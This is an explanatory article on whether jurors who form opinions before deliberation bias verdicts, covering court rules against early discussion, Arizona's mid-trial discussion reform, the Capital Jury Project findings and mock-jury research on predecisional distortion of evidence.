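# Whether premature opinions bias jury verdicts and other group judgements

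## What is a premature opinion, and why do courts warn jurors against it?

A jury is a group of ordinary citizens, often twelve, who hear a dispute in court and decide it together. Trial judges in the United States tell jurors to keep an open mind until the end of the case, and most also tell them not to discuss it among themselves before then. Courts give both warnings because they believe that a juror who makes up her mind early will consider the rest of the trial less carefully and may sway other jurors. They held this belief long before anyone tested it. Whether it is true, and how much early opinions affect verdicts, are questions of fact that also apply to any other group that hears a case in stages before deciding it.

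### Where in a trial an opinion is premature

After the jurors take their oath, the trial judge gives them preliminary directions, and the lawyers for each side make opening statements outlining what they expect the evidence to show. The side that brought the case then presents its evidence. This is the prosecution in a criminal case and the plaintiff in a civil case, which is a dispute between parties, usually over money. Its lawyers call witnesses, and the other side's lawyers cross-examine them. The defence then calls its own witnesses, and the lawyers for both sides make closing arguments. The judge then instructs the jury, explaining the law it must apply, including who has to prove what and how convincingly. The jurors begin deliberation, their formal discussion, only after these instructions, and it ends in a verdict or a deadlock.

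A premature opinion is an opinion on the outcome that a juror forms before hearing all the evidence and the judge's instructions on the law. For example, a juror might decide for the plaintiff after the first three witnesses, or after hearing every witness but before the judge has explained what counts as negligence. Most courts also want jurors to wait for the closing arguments, which usually makes no difference because the instructions tend to come last. It can matter in Indiana, where Indiana Jury Rules' *Rule 26. Final Instructions* (2011) allows the judge to give some or all of the final instructions before the closing arguments.

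People tend to confuse four things that a juror might have or do before deliberation. A leaning is a tentative preference for one side that the juror is still ready to give up. A commitment is a preference that the juror no longer treats as open to later evidence or instruction. An early verdict statement is an explicit remark, made before deliberation, on who should win or how much the defendant should pay. It may express either a leaning or a commitment, though jurors can also keep these private. Finally, jurors can talk about the evidence without stating any preference.

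*Civil Jury Trial Discussions in Colorado*, written by a trial judge there, gives examples of what jurors in the state may say to each other before deliberation. They may discuss what a witness said and whether they believe it, but they may not say "Plaintiff should lose." The distinction is clear enough in a case with many issues. But when the verdict depends entirely on one witness's word, a juror who calls her a liar has more or less said how they would vote.

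### The traditional ban

*Winebrenner v. United States* (1945), a decision by the federal appeals court for the Eighth Circuit in a wartime corruption case, is a leading statement of the argument against early discussion. Prosecutors accused Cornelius Loose, who advised the Army Air Forces on purchasing, of steering contracts towards firms that would use materials sold by his friend Dahne Winebrenner. On the first day, the trial judge told the jurors that they could discuss the case with each other, but not with outsiders. Defence counsel objected that the jury would hear only the government's evidence for days, and that one juror who took a firm view from it "could poison the entire jury panel".

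The trial judge gave them part of what they wanted. He thought it was natural for people doing a job together to talk about it, and he was reluctant to forbid this. He told the jurors to avoid discussion as far as necessary to keep from forming "definite, fixed ideas" that later evidence could not change. They could lean toward a verdict as long as they did not commit to one. The jury convicted both men after a seven-week trial, but the appeals court overturned the convictions because of what the trial judge had said about discussion.

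Some of the majority's reasons concerned what jurors do not yet know partway through a trial. They have not heard the other side's evidence, the closing arguments or the judge's instructions, and in 1945 they learned only at the end that the law presumes a defendant innocent. The offence in this case was technical, and the instructions on it ran to eighteen pages. Many courts now use pre-instruction, which means explaining the relevant law before the evidence begins. Indiana Jury Rules' *Rule 20. Preliminary Instructions* (2010), for instance, requires the trial judge to cover the issues and the burdens of proof before the opening statements. Pre-instruction weakens the argument that jurors do not yet know the law, but not the argument that they have not heard all the evidence.

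The majority also worried that premature opinions would shift the burden of proof. If jurors form the opinion during the prosecution's case that the defendants are guilty, only evidence can remove it, so the defendants have to disprove their guilt even though the law requires the government to prove it.

Another reason is psychological. A juror who has told the others his opinion will pay special attention to testimony that supports it, and he will be embarrassed to change his mind in front of them. The Eighth Circuit cited two older judges in support, though they made different points. At the trial of Aaron Burr, Chief Justice John Marshall wrote that a person who already holds an opinion, having heard the testimony before, "will listen with more favor" to whatever confirms it. In an Iowa railroad case, Judge Love wrote about people who declare an opinion in public and then stand by it "in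 defiance of evidence". A ban on talking can stop jurors from declaring an opinion but not from having one, so if Marshall was right, a silent juror with a fixed view is a problem too.

Finally, the majority objected that jurors might form opinions in small groups, when defendants are entitled to the judgement of the whole jury. An alternate juror, who replaces any juror who drops out, might also join these discussions and influence a verdict without having a vote on it.

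None of this was evidence that anything had gone wrong. The majority conceded that nobody could tell what effect the trial judge's words had, and reversed the convictions on the principle that courts must hear the accused before condemning him. Judge Woodrough, dissenting, found no hint in the record that any juror had spoken improperly. He thought the defendants plainly guilty and did not believe that honest people could work together for weeks in silence "like automatons or oysters".

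The ban remains the usual practice. Iowa's version, *Rule 1.927. Separation and deliberation of jury* (2002), forbids jurors to converse about the trial but requires them only to avoid forming an opinion "as far as possible". The weaker requirement is sensible because a judge can't check whether jurors have formed an opinion.

### Arizona's rule

In 1995 Arizona changed its civil rules and became the first state to authorise mid-trial discussion, in which jurors talk about the evidence during breaks. A committee under Judge B. Michael Dann had proposed the change for both civil and criminal trials in its report *Jurors: The Power of 12*, but the state's supreme court accepted it for civil trials only. *Juror Discussions During Civil Trials* (Diamond, Vidmar and colleagues, 2003), a test of the reform using videotapes of fifty Arizona juries, reproduces the rule, then numbered 39(f). It allows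 jurors to discuss the evidence among themselves in the jury room during recesses, when all of them are present, provided that they "reserve judgment about the outcome of the case until deliberations commence". The trial judge may limit or forbid the discussions for good cause.

The committee had four aims:

- Jurors would understand the evidence better if they could talk it through.
- They could raise questions and share impressions promptly, before they forgot them.
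- A juror's tentative judgements might come to the surface, where the group could test them against what the others knew.
- With a permitted outlet, jurors might hold fewer "fugitive" conversations and form fewer cliques. One court had learned of jurors who shared a car to the courthouse and had formed opinions about the evidence on the way.

The first three aims were based on the view that jurors interpret evidence as it arrives, whatever the trial judge tells them. A juror who mishears a witness early in the trial may misread all the later evidence that depends on that testimony, unless another juror corrects her. The Eighth Circuit was also worried about early impressions, but here that worry is a reason to let jurors discuss the case during the trial.

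The hope of testing tentative judgements is hard to reconcile with the rest of the scheme. Arizona's standard instruction of the period told jurors not to discuss who should win, let alone decide it. Jurors who obeyed could test each other's views of a witness or an exhibit, but they would keep quiet about any leaning on the outcome, which is what courts fear most, so nobody would challenge it.

Later wording is looser. For civil trials, the State Bar of Arizona's *Preliminary Instructions* (2020) tell jurors who may discuss the evidence not to "form final opinions" about any fact or about the outcome until the end. This warning against commitment is close to the one in *Winebrenner*, where the trial judge had asked jurors not to make up their minds "finally and definitely". Jurors in Arizona's criminal courts still get the stricter version. Under *Rule 19.3* (2017) of the Arizona Rules of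 Criminal Procedure, they may not talk about the case, or form or express any opinion on it, until the trial judge submits it to them.

A handful of other jurisdictions have followed in letting jurors discuss the case before deliberations. Colorado began with a pilot programme in 1998 and in 2010 wrote the practice into its rules for civil trials in its district courts. *Civil Jury Trial Discussions in Colorado* also lists Indiana, North Dakota and the District of Columbia, where each trial judge decides whether to allow it. North Dakota allows it only in civil trials, and only if nobody objects, according to North Dakota Courts' *Rule 6.11 Predeliberation Discussion by Jurors* (2025). Michigan also allows it in civil cases, according to Michigan Courts' *Issues Affecting the Jury During Trial*. So does New Mexico, but its standard instruction, in NMOneSource's *Conduct of jurors*, adds that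 jurors must not try to convince each other of the final outcome. Indiana goes furthest, allowing these discussions in criminal trials too. Its rule is in tension with a state statute on what trial judges must tell criminal juries, and a separate opinion at the Indiana Supreme Court has called for the court to give guidance on the conflict.

### What the worry amounts to

The case against premature opinions rests on three linked claims: jurors form opinions early, those opinions influence how they take in later evidence, and the opinions change the group's verdict as well as the individual juror's vote.

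Any of these can be true while the next is false. A juror may lean towards the plaintiff early in the trial, then drop that view when the defence expert testifies. Or she may judge that expert unfairly and keep her view during deliberations, but be outvoted eleven to one. Jurors' early opinions may also offset each other if some favour the plaintiff and others the defendant. An early opinion could also affect the verdict without biasing how anyone hears the evidence. The juror whom defence counsel feared in *Winebrenner* would have done this by persuading the other jurors.

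Diamond and colleagues point out that jurors may form early judgements even when they are forbidden to discuss the case, so the practical issue is how much discussion adds. They note that critics of Arizona's rule are inconsistent, because they doubt that jurors will respect limits on discussion but trust them to obey an order to keep silent. They cite one estimate that up to 44% of jurors ignore that order. If the true figure is anywhere near that, studies that compare juries allowed to talk with juries forbidden to talk measure only the effect of additional discussion, because many jurors in the second group talk too.

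Whether a verdict is biased depends on what one compares it with, and there are at least four possible comparisons. The most direct is with the verdict the same jury would have reached without the early opinion, which is the comparison most people have in mind when they talk about influence. Nobody can observe that verdict, because each jury tries its case only once. Researchers can approximate it by showing the same evidence to many mock juries (groups of research participants who decide a simulated case) and randomly varying whatever might produce an early opinion.

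For real trials, researchers often compare the jury's verdict with the one the trial judge says he or she would have reached alone. The judge is experienced and saw the same witnesses, but a jury can disagree with the judge for respectable reasons, and some would say that this is the point of having a jury. A known right answer would be a better benchmark, but trials rarely have one, unlike some laboratory problems. Researchers can also compare the verdict with the vote jurors would have cast without any discussion. This isolates the effect of discussion, but it misses the effect of any early opinions that had already shaped the private votes.

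A verdict can be biased by one of these yardsticks and not by another. Suppose a juror decides on the first morning that the defendant ran a red light, persuades a wavering jury, and is right. Her early opinion changed the verdict, so it is biased relative to what the jury would otherwise have decided, even though it is correct. Early opinions can also influence verdicts without favouring one side over many trials. If they tip as many verdicts to plaintiffs as to defendants, the overall rate at which plaintiffs win will not change, even though individual litigants have won or lost because of them.

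The main difficulty in studying whether early opinions bias verdicts is that the evidence produces both. If the plaintiff has a strong case, jurors will probably begin to favour her early on and find for her at the end, even if their early opinions have no effect on the verdict.

Jurors' early leanings can often match verdicts even if they have no influence on them. Imagine a hundred trials, half with strong cases for the plaintiff and half with weak ones. In the strong cases, a randomly chosen juror has an 80% chance of leaning to the plaintiff at the halfway point, and the jury has a 90% chance of finding for her. In the weak cases, the chances are 20% and 10%. Suppose that early leanings have no influence, so that among cases of equal strength a juror's leaning doesn't help predict the verdict. In the strong cases, leaning and verdict will both favour the plaintiff 72% of the time (0.8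 × 0.9) and both favour the defendant 2% of the time (0.2 × 0.1), so they will agree 74% of the time. The weak cases give the same total. An observer who polled one juror halfway through each trial would therefore predict about three in four verdicts correctly, and might well conclude that early opinions decide cases.

To show that early opinions influence verdicts, a researcher has to hold the evidence fixed while the early opinions vary. Experimenters can do this with mock juries. Researchers who study real trials need a separate measure of how strong the evidence was. The most convenient one is the trial judge's own view, but the judge heard the same witnesses in the same order and may also have formed an opinion early.

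## When do jurors start to lean and make up their minds?

Many trial lawyers believe that jurors decide a case during the opening statements or soon after them. Alfred Julien, a well-known American litigator, wrote that jurors tend to say "there was nothing left to the case" after the opening statements. The jury consultants Donald Vinson and David Davis claimed in *Jury Persuasion* (1996) that the vast majority of jurors have a "verdict predisposition" by then that closely matches their final verdict. Waters and Hans, in *A Jury of One*, quote both passages as examples of what people conclude from long experience of jury trials. The jurors Julien describes seem to have made up their minds, but Vinson and Davis may mean only that jurors are leaning towards a verdict.

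A popular version of the claim is that 80% of jurors decide this early. JD Supra's *Respect Your Jury's Informational Phase* calls this false folklore that people repeat without a reference. IMS Legal's *Do Jurors Decide After Opening Statements* traces the belief to a misreading of *The American Jury*, a 1966 book by Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel. The research behind the book compared juries' decisions with trial judges' and looked at how jurors changed their minds in deliberation. One of the authors later pointed out that the words "opening statement" do not appear in the book.

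### Civil jurors in Arizona

The best evidence from civil trials comes from Arizona. In *The Timing of Opinion Formation by Jurors in Civil Cases*, Hannaford-Agor, Hans and colleagues (2000) analysed questionnaires from 1,385 jurors in 172 trials. The jurors reported when they began to form an opinion, whether and when they changed their minds, and when they decided on the outcome. The researchers compared these answers with three competing models of how jurors decide.

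The questionnaires came from an experiment to evaluate the state's 1995 reform. *Permitting Jury Discussions During Trial* describes how researchers randomly assigned trials either to allow jurors to discuss the evidence mid-trial or to forbid it. The timing figures therefore combine jurors who could discuss the evidence as they heard it with jurors who were told not to.

Jurors began to lean at many different points. According to Waters and Hans's summary, between 19% and 24% began during the plaintiff's evidence, and similar shares began during the defence's evidence or only in deliberation. These were the three most common answers, so no more than about one juror in five can have started to lean during the opening statements. For a later study of felony trials in four cities, Waters and Hans put that share at 9%. In that study, 62% of jurors also said they had changed their minds at least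 once. The lawyers' claim is wrong for both kinds of trial, even if it is only about leanings.

Jurors made up their minds later than they began to lean. By far the most common answer was that they decided during deliberation, and 46% of the Arizona jurors said so. Waters and Hans conclude that civil jurors seem to wait until they have heard both sides.

That is a little generous, because if 46% of jurors made up their minds in deliberation, up to 54% did so earlier. Some of them will have waited for the closing arguments and the instructions, so the share who committed prematurely must be lower than 54%, but it could still be large. Only 19% to 24% first leaned in deliberation, so roughly three-quarters had leaned one way or the other before it began. The Arizona results rule out the idea that most jurors decide at the start, but they are compatible with many jurors deciding before the end.

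Jurors also made up their minds later in complex cases, and they took longer both to lean and to decide in weaker cases. This is what we would expect if jurors respond to evidence, so early opinions are probably most common in the cases where they are most likely to be right.

Education was the only demographic characteristic that made a difference. More educated jurors began to lean earlier, but they also changed their minds more often and decided later. So a juror who leans early has not necessarily stopped listening and will not necessarily decide early.

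### Capital trials and the Capital Jury Project

The strongest support for the worry about premature opinions comes from death penalty trials. In 1972 the US Supreme Court ruled that juries were imposing death sentences arbitrarily. Four years later it approved new state laws that split these trials into two stages and gave jurors guidance on the sentence.

In the first stage, the jury decides whether the defendant is guilty of capital murder, a murder for which the law allows a death sentence. If it convicts, the same jurors go on to a penalty stage. In *Cross-Overs—Capital Jurors Who Change Their Minds About the Punishment*, Sandys explains that they then hear about aggravating circumstances, which count in favour of death, and mitigating circumstances, which count against it. A previous murder conviction is an aggravating circumstance, and the defendant's youth or mental disturbance is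 a mitigating one. The judge instructs the jurors on how to use this evidence, and they deliberate again. The Supreme Court has ruled that no state may make a death sentence automatic for any murder. A juror who settles on the punishment during the first stage therefore does so before hearing most of the evidence and all of the instructions meant to guide the choice.

In 1990, criminologists, social psychologists and legal scholars at several universities began the Capital Jury Project to find out how jurors actually make this decision. Bowers reports in *The Capital Jury Project* that the interviews with jurors lasted three to four hours. Foglia, in *Affidavit of Wanda Foglia*, gives results for the full sample of 1,198 jurors from 353 trials in fourteen states. She has worked on the project since 1996 and has testified about capital juries in more than fifty cases. She prepared the affidavit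 for another case.

Interviewers asked the jurors to recall whether, after the guilty verdict but before hearing anything about punishment, they thought the defendant should get a death sentence or a life sentence, or were undecided. Of the 1,135 who answered, 30.3% said death, 18.9% said life and 50.8% said undecided. The undecided share ranged from 39% in Georgia to 58% in California. A follow-up study in seven states, covering trials between 1999 and 2009, found similar percentages.

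Foglia puts the margin of error for these national figures at three percentage points or less, which is too low. The calculation treats the jurors as independent draws from all capital jurors, but they came in groups that had sat through the same trial. The researchers also chose trials so that about half ended in a death sentence and half in a life sentence, because they wanted to compare the two.

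The equal split between life and death cases affects the overall figure. Foglia reports that premature decisions and the other errors she describes were more common among jurors in death cases, though still substantial in life cases. In Kentucky, Sandys found substantially more life cases than death cases during the study period, so an equal split gives death cases too much weight. The figure of about half may therefore be somewhat too high for a typical capital trial there, but not by enough to make early opinions rare.

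### How firm the early opinions were

An answer to the project's main question could describe a leaning or a commitment, so the interviewers also asked how strongly jurors had held their view. *Foreclosed Impartiality in Capital Sentencing* (Bowers, Sandys and Steiner, 1998) analysed the answers of 916 jurors from 257 trials in eleven states, an earlier and smaller version of the full sample. Of the jurors who already favoured death after the first stage, 67% said they had been "absolutely convinced", as did 60% of those who favoured life. Most of the rest had been "pretty sure", and 5% or fewer in either group had been "not too sure".

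Before the penalty stage began, about 31% of all jurors who answered the main question, including the undecided, were absolutely convinced of what the sentence should be. This is a better estimate of premature commitment than the 48% who favoured one sentence or the other, but it is still imperfect because a convinced juror can change her mind.

Jurors who waited were less sure than the early deciders had been, even though they had heard much more by the time they decided. Among those who were undecided after the first stage and came to favour death during the penalty stage, 59% were absolutely convinced after hearing all the evidence and the instructions.

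Bowers and colleagues then tracked each juror's position at four points: after the guilty verdict, after the instructions on punishment, at the jury's first vote on punishment and at its final vote. About 59% of the jurors who began in favour of death kept that position at all four points, and 60% of those who began in favour of life kept theirs. The undecided jurors had no typical route. The table below gives the final votes, counting only routes that at least 5% of each group followed. Jurors who took rarer routes are in the last column, so the true totals for death and life are somewhat higher than shown.

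| Position after the guilty verdict | Final vote for death | Final vote for life | Rarer routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 65% | 19% | 16% |
| Undecided | 51% | 33% | 17% |
| Life | 13% | 70% | 17% |

Jurors' early opinions were clearly associated with their final votes. Jurors who first favoured a death sentence were only moderately more likely than undecided jurors to vote for one in the end, because many of the undecided also came to favour death. Jurors who first favoured a life sentence differed much more from the undecided in their final votes.

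Almost all of the 19% in the top row had favoured death up to and including the first vote on punishment, and switched only at the final vote. Bowers and colleagues think that most of these jurors gave way reluctantly to avoid a deadlock, rather than because they had come to believe that the defendant deserved to live. If so, they lost despite being fully committed to a death sentence. This may be partly because a single juror who finds the mitigating evidence sufficient can often block a death sentence, which gives an early supporter of a life sentence more power than an early supporter of death.

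The table can't show how far early opinions changed sentences, because a particularly brutal murder makes jurors more likely both to favour a death sentence early and to impose one. Jurors may keep an early view because it leads them to hear later evidence as more favourable to their side than it is, which researchers call predecisional distortion. Or they may keep it because the later evidence gave them little reason to change it.

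### Where the early opinions came from

The jurors who had taken an early position also said when they first knew what the punishment should be. The most common answer was during the evidence on guilt, given by 55% of those who favoured death and 39% of those who favoured life. One juror said it was "when the D.A. handed us the pictures". More of the jurors who favoured life (28%) than of those who favoured death (10%) said they reached their view while deliberating on guilt. The interviewers' prompts did not mention opening statements, so jurors persuaded by those statements may have credited the evidence instead. The project therefore can't test the lawyers' claim directly.

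Some jurors seem to have formed most of their opinion about the sentence before the trial. A juror from Florida said, "as I knew he was guilty, I knew he should get death." Bowers and colleagues asked jurors whether death was the only acceptable punishment for each of seven kinds of murder. More than half said it was for a planned, premeditated murder. Among jurors who favoured death early, 37% said it was for at least six of the seven kinds, compared with 19% of the undecided and 8% of those who favoured life early. For a juror who holds this view, a guilty verdict settles the sentence, and evidence about the defendant's childhood will make no difference.

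The interviewers asked these questions after the trial, so serving on a capital jury might itself have hardened jurors' views on the death penalty. Bowers and colleagues tested for this and concluded that, for jurors who favoured death, the beliefs came before jury service. Their evidence did not support the same conclusion for the beliefs that distinguished jurors who favoured life.

About four in ten jurors said that, while deciding guilt, their jury had talked about whether the defendant would or should get the death penalty, although punishment was legally irrelevant at that stage. Sometimes another juror, often the foreman, cut the conversation short, but in other juries it became a negotiation. An Alabama juror described two colleagues who would not convict the defendant of capital murder unless the rest promised not to recommend death. The others agreed, so the jury had in effect decided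 the sentence before the penalty stage began. A South Carolina juror who described a similar bargain said the jury spent four days on guilt and two hours on the sentence.

These bargains are the clearest sign in the interviews that premature opinions can change a jury's decisions. If jurors who doubted that the crime was capital murder voted to convict on that charge in exchange for sparing the defendant's life, the bargains changed the verdict on guilt as well as the sentence. But the examples come from jurors' own accounts, and Bowers and colleagues do not estimate how many verdicts involved a deal.

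### Why the two studies differ

The Arizona study and the Capital Jury Project seem to conflict. Nearly half of the civil jurors in the Arizona study made up their minds only in deliberation, while nearly half of the capital jurors in the Capital Jury Project had a view on punishment before hearing any of the evidence presented on it.

Part of the difference arises because the Arizona researchers asked jurors when they had made up their minds, while the Capital Jury Project asked what jurors had thought at one particular moment. A civil juror who began to lean towards the plaintiff on the second day but decided during deliberation would count as a late decider in the Arizona study. If she had been asked a question like the project's about the end of the evidence, she would have named a side. About three-quarters of the Arizona jurors would have done the same if they still held their earlier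 leanings.

Capital jurors stand out for how early they settle on the sentence, but they look much like civil jurors on guilt, which is closer to the decision a civil jury makes. Bowers and colleagues also asked capital jurors what they had thought about guilt after the judge's instructions on it but before deliberating. About 22% of the whole sample were undecided, close to the share of Arizona jurors who did not lean either way until deliberation.

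By the time capital jurors choose a sentence, they have sat through a full trial and agreed unanimously that the defendant committed capital murder, whereas a civil juror halfway through a trial has heard only one side. Capital jurors also know how the victim died, which they may legitimately consider in choosing the sentence. Their early opinions about the sentence are premature because they form them before hearing most of the mitigating evidence, which the defence usually presents at the penalty stage, and before being instructed on how to weigh it.

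Capital jurors are also an unusual group. During jury selection, the trial judge excuses anyone whose opposition to the death penalty would prevent them from following the law on sentencing or substantially impair their ability to do so. The judge should also excuse people who would automatically vote for death, but jurors' answers about acceptable punishments suggest that many remain. This selection removes some of the jurors most likely to favour life early, which probably helps explain why early views for death outnumbered early views for life by about three to two.

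### What jurors can remember

Both studies depend on what jurors remembered, and were willing to say, after the trial. *Ask and What Shall Ye Receive* (2011), a critical guide to juror interview research, explains that researchers use interviews because records of trial outcomes can't answer many questions about how juries work, and because talking to real jurors avoids doubts about whether mock juries behave like real ones. But jurors' reports about their own thinking can be wrong in ways that are hard to detect.

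The simplest problem is that some jurors were interviewed years after the trial. To find enough death cases in Kentucky, Sandys included all those since 1985, and five of the fifteen dated from 1985 or 1986. The project did not begin until late 1990, so some jurors had to recall what they had thought at a particular point in a trial four or more years earlier. They might easily have confused the deliberations on guilt with those on punishment. Bowers and colleagues checked for this by comparing answers from members of the same jury, and concluded that the reports of early talk about punishment were genuine.

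Jurors also know how the trial ended, so someone who voted for death may remember having favoured it all along. This would make early opinions look more common and more lasting than they were. Yet many jurors reported changing their minds, including some who had favoured death until the final vote and then voted for life. Because of hindsight, jurors may still have changed their minds more often than they reported.

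The opposite error is also likely. Trial judges tell jurors to keep an open mind, so a juror who made up her mind on the first day has a reason to say she decided later. This could inflate the 46% who said they decided during deliberation. It explains the Capital Jury Project's results less well, because those jurors admitted to deciding early.

An opening statement may take an hour and the evidence several days, so most jurors would start to lean during the evidence even if they were equally likely to do so at any moment. Finding that only a small percentage start to lean during opening statements refutes the claim that most jurors decide then, but it does not show that opening statements are less persuasive per minute than witnesses.

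Asking people for their opinions repeatedly during a trial would avoid most errors of memory, but this is difficult in real courts. Waters and Hans report that the advisers to the four-city felony study recommended against asking jurors when they had made up their minds, even after the trial, because the answers might be grounds to challenge the verdict.

Researchers can question mock jurors repeatedly during a trial. Waters and Hans cite H. P. Weld and E. R. Danzig's *A Study of the Way in Which a Verdict Is Reached by a Jury* (1940) and later mock-jury research as evidence that jurors revise their preferences throughout the trial and in deliberation. This agrees with what the felony jurors remembered about changing their minds. However, a juror who has to state an opinion every hour may form one sooner than she otherwise would, or feel obliged to stand by it.

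## Does an early leaning change how a juror takes in later evidence?

A juror's early leaning does harm mainly if it changes how she takes in the rest of the trial. Chief Justice Marshall doubted that people can prevent this, and since the 1990s psychologists have been testing for the effect he described, which they call predecisional distortion.

Much of the research concerns shoppers rather than jurors. In *The distortion of information during decisions*, Russo and Medvec (1996) found that participants distorted information both when they began with a preference and when they developed one along the way. In both cases the distortion was larger than the familiar tendency to exaggerate the merits of an option after choosing it. *Predecisional distortion of product information*, a later paper on choices between brands, reports that distortion before a choice was roughly twice as large as distortion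 after it. If trials work the same way, the trial judge in *Winebrenner* worried too little about leanings, because a leaning may be enough to change how jurors interpret later evidence.

### How researchers measure distortion

Researchers usually show participants one item of evidence at a time. After each item, participants rate how far it favours either verdict, say which verdict they are leaning towards, and say how confident they are that this will be their final verdict (Marshall, 2015, *Predecisional Information Distortion of Trial Evidence*). The researchers then compare each rating of the evidence with the average from a control group who rated the same item without having a leaning. Marshall's control group had 106 members. She attached each item to a different crime and defendant so that they could not form a view of any one case.

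Suppose the scale runs from 1 (favours not guilty) to 9 (favours guilty), and the control group rates a bank record 5.7 on average. A participant who leans towards acquittal rates it 4. Her distortion score is 1.7, because she read the record as 1.7 points better for her side than people without a leaning did. If she had leaned towards conviction, the same rating would have scored −1.7.

A positive average score does not prove that leanings change how people read evidence. A juror's distrust of accountants may make him lean towards convicting one after the first item of evidence and also make him find the second item incriminating. His leaning would then predict his next rating without having caused it. Researchers can rule this out by randomly choosing which side's evidence comes first. They can also ask the same people to rate the information separately, when they have no choice to make.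 In *Predecisional Information Distortion*, a review of the field, DeKay (2015) reports that distortion still predicted people's choices after he and his colleagues took account of these separate ratings.

How researchers ask for ratings can also affect the results. Nurek and Kostopoulou (2016), in *What You Find Depends on How You Measure It*, asked fifty family doctors to think aloud while weighing two possible diagnoses. Half rated each symptom on a single scale running from one diagnosis to the other, and the other half rated separately how strongly it supported each diagnosis. The two groups differed in how readily they downplayed the diagnosis they thought less likely. This is a reason to be cautious about the exact size of any distortion score.

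### Experiments with mock jurors

Kurt Carlson and Edward Russo, then at Cornell, used mock trials to test whether jurors distort new evidence to favor the verdict they are leaning toward. According to the American Psychological Association's *Jurors Distort Evidence to Favor Their Tentative Verdict* (2001), students read the opening arguments and witness statements in a civil case (126 students) and a criminal case (122). The researchers then repeated the experiment with 148 prospective jurors at a Wisconsin courthouse. They found some distortion in 75% of the students and 85% of the prospective jurors, and the distortion was about twice as large among the prospective jurors. In both groups, the more confident people were in their leaning, the more they distorted the evidence.

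The percentages are less dramatic than they sound, because if "some distortion" means any score above zero, random variation alone would produce it in about half of the participants. Carlson and Russo also let leanings develop naturally, so attitudes that people brought with them could explain part of the result. They thought the prospective jurors distorted more because they had stronger prior beliefs, but strong beliefs about, say, people who sue could have influenced both the jurors' leanings and their ratings of each witness.

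Marshall instead objected that none of the evidence in these cases clearly supported either side. Real trials contain stronger evidence, and jurors know that the lawyers are trying to persuade them. She gave 301 online participants six items of evidence about a man accused of embezzling from his employer. One item strongly favoured the prosecution, one strongly favoured the defence and four were neutral. She randomly chose which of the strong items came first and put the other last.

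Participants read the evidence as more favourable to whichever side had the strong item at the start, whether or not Marshall told them which side each item came from. She assigned the order at random, so prior attitudes can't explain this difference.

But the order had no detectable effect on verdicts. About 74% of participants acquitted, regardless of which strong item they saw first, and Marshall suggests that their general reluctance to convict may explain why. The strong item for the other side also came last, when participants were about to decide, which may have mattered too.

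Other experiments suggest that distortion can affect verdicts. *Understanding pretrial publicity* (Hope, Memon and McGeorge, 2004) reports a mock trial with 116 students eligible for jury service. Those who had seen negative publicity about the defendant convicted more often and distorted the testimony more in favour of the prosecution. The distortion statistically accounted for the effect of the publicity on their verdicts, as we would expect if publicity creates a leaning that then affects how people hear the witnesses. But the researchers randomised the publicity and not the distortion, so the study is weaker evidence that distortion affects verdicts than an experiment that randomised distortion would be.

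DeKay reports that, outside the courtroom, changing only the order of information typically shifts the share of people who choose a given option by 20 to 30 percentage points or more. In studies of doctors making diagnoses, however, either the later information had more influence or the order made no difference. DeKay suspects this was because the researchers asked one question about all the early symptoms together but several about each later symptom. Still, these studies and Marshall's are reason not to assume that the side heard first will win.

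### Evidence that comes to agree

*It Must Have Been Him* (Carbone, 2015) describes related experiments by Holyoak, Simon and their colleagues. Participants first rated pieces of evidence in short, unrelated stories, then judged a single ambiguous case containing the same kinds of evidence. In the stories, a participant's view of an eyewitness was only weakly related to their view of a fingerprint match. By the end of the case, the two were correlated. People who acquitted had come to believe the evidence for innocence more and the evidence for guilt less, while people who convicted had shifted in the opposite direction.

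Some of this shift is reasonable. The participants rated things like how likely an eyewitness was to have identified the right man. If the fingerprints suggest that he did it, the witness who picked him out is probably right, and a juror who revises her view of the witness for this reason is using all the evidence. The three-question method largely avoids the problem because its questions are about what the new item adds. Reasonable revision doesn't explain how confident people became, though. About half of Holyoak and Simon's participants convicted and half acquitted, so about half must have been wrong, yet nearly all gave the highest or second-highest confidence rating.

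Carbone repeated the test with 306 mock jurors, randomising both the order of the evidence and which side each item supported. The jurors' leanings partway through the case biased how they read later ambiguous evidence, and they were unaware that their views of the evidence had shifted. He found no such shift in a separate study of public defenders, who represent defendants who can't afford a lawyer. Their training may explain the difference, but so may their task, because they were considering plea bargains rather than verdicts.

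### Why jurors can't wait to interpret

The story model, developed by the psychologists Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie, is the most widely accepted account of how individual jurors decide, and it helps to explain why distortion is so common. In this model, jurors turn the evidence into a story about what happened and why. They then learn from the trial judge what each possible verdict requires, and choose the one that best fits their story.

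A juror may consider several stories. Marshall explains that the most coherent one will prevail. A story is more coherent when its parts do not contradict each other, it leaves out nothing important, and it fits what the juror knows of the world. Jurors know different things about the world, so one may think that a man who carries a knife must be planning to use it, while another, from a neighbourhood where people carry knives for protection, may not.

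If this is right, jurors can't follow an instruction not to interpret the evidence until the end. Witnesses answer lawyers' questions, often out of chronological order, and many of their answers mean nothing without some idea of what happened. Diamond and Salerno write in *Empirical analysis of juries in tort cases* that jurors fill in gaps and interpret ambiguities as they listen. So a juror who hears that the defendant left a party early has to guess why, and the guess will affect how she hears the next witness.

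But a juror can give up a story more easily than a commitment to a verdict. If a receipt puts the defendant in another city, the juror's story may no longer make sense, and she can replace it. Diamond and Salerno report that many jurors in the real civil juries they observed began deliberation with only tentative views of what had happened and a rough understanding of the law. These jurors had interpreted evidence for days without settling on a verdict.

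The story model does not predict how much a juror's favourite story will change her reading of a particular item of evidence, which is what distortion scores measure. Under the model, a juror could also keep two stories going and favour neither, in which case she would be interpreting the evidence early without leaning towards a verdict.

### How much a small distortion can matter

Suppose a juror in a civil case starts at even odds. The plaintiff's evidence doubles the odds in the plaintiff's favour to 2 to 1, or about 67%. The defence evidence is equally strong, so it should halve the odds and return her to 50%. But if she now leans towards the plaintiff and therefore treats the defence evidence as dividing the odds by only 1.5, she ends at 2 to 1.5, or about 57%.

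Plaintiffs in most civil cases need only show that their claim is more likely true than not, so this juror will vote for the plaintiff even though the evidence favours neither side. If she had heard the defence first and distorted the plaintiff's evidence by the same amount, she would have ended up thinking the plaintiff's claim was about 43% likely to be true, and voted for the defendant.

These errors can accumulate and make people very confident about a balanced case. Suppose the juror hears more pairs of equally strong items, and she takes each item for the plaintiff at face value but discounts each item for the defence as before. Each pair multiplies the odds in the plaintiff's favour by 4/3. She is at about 70% after three pairs and about 81% after five.

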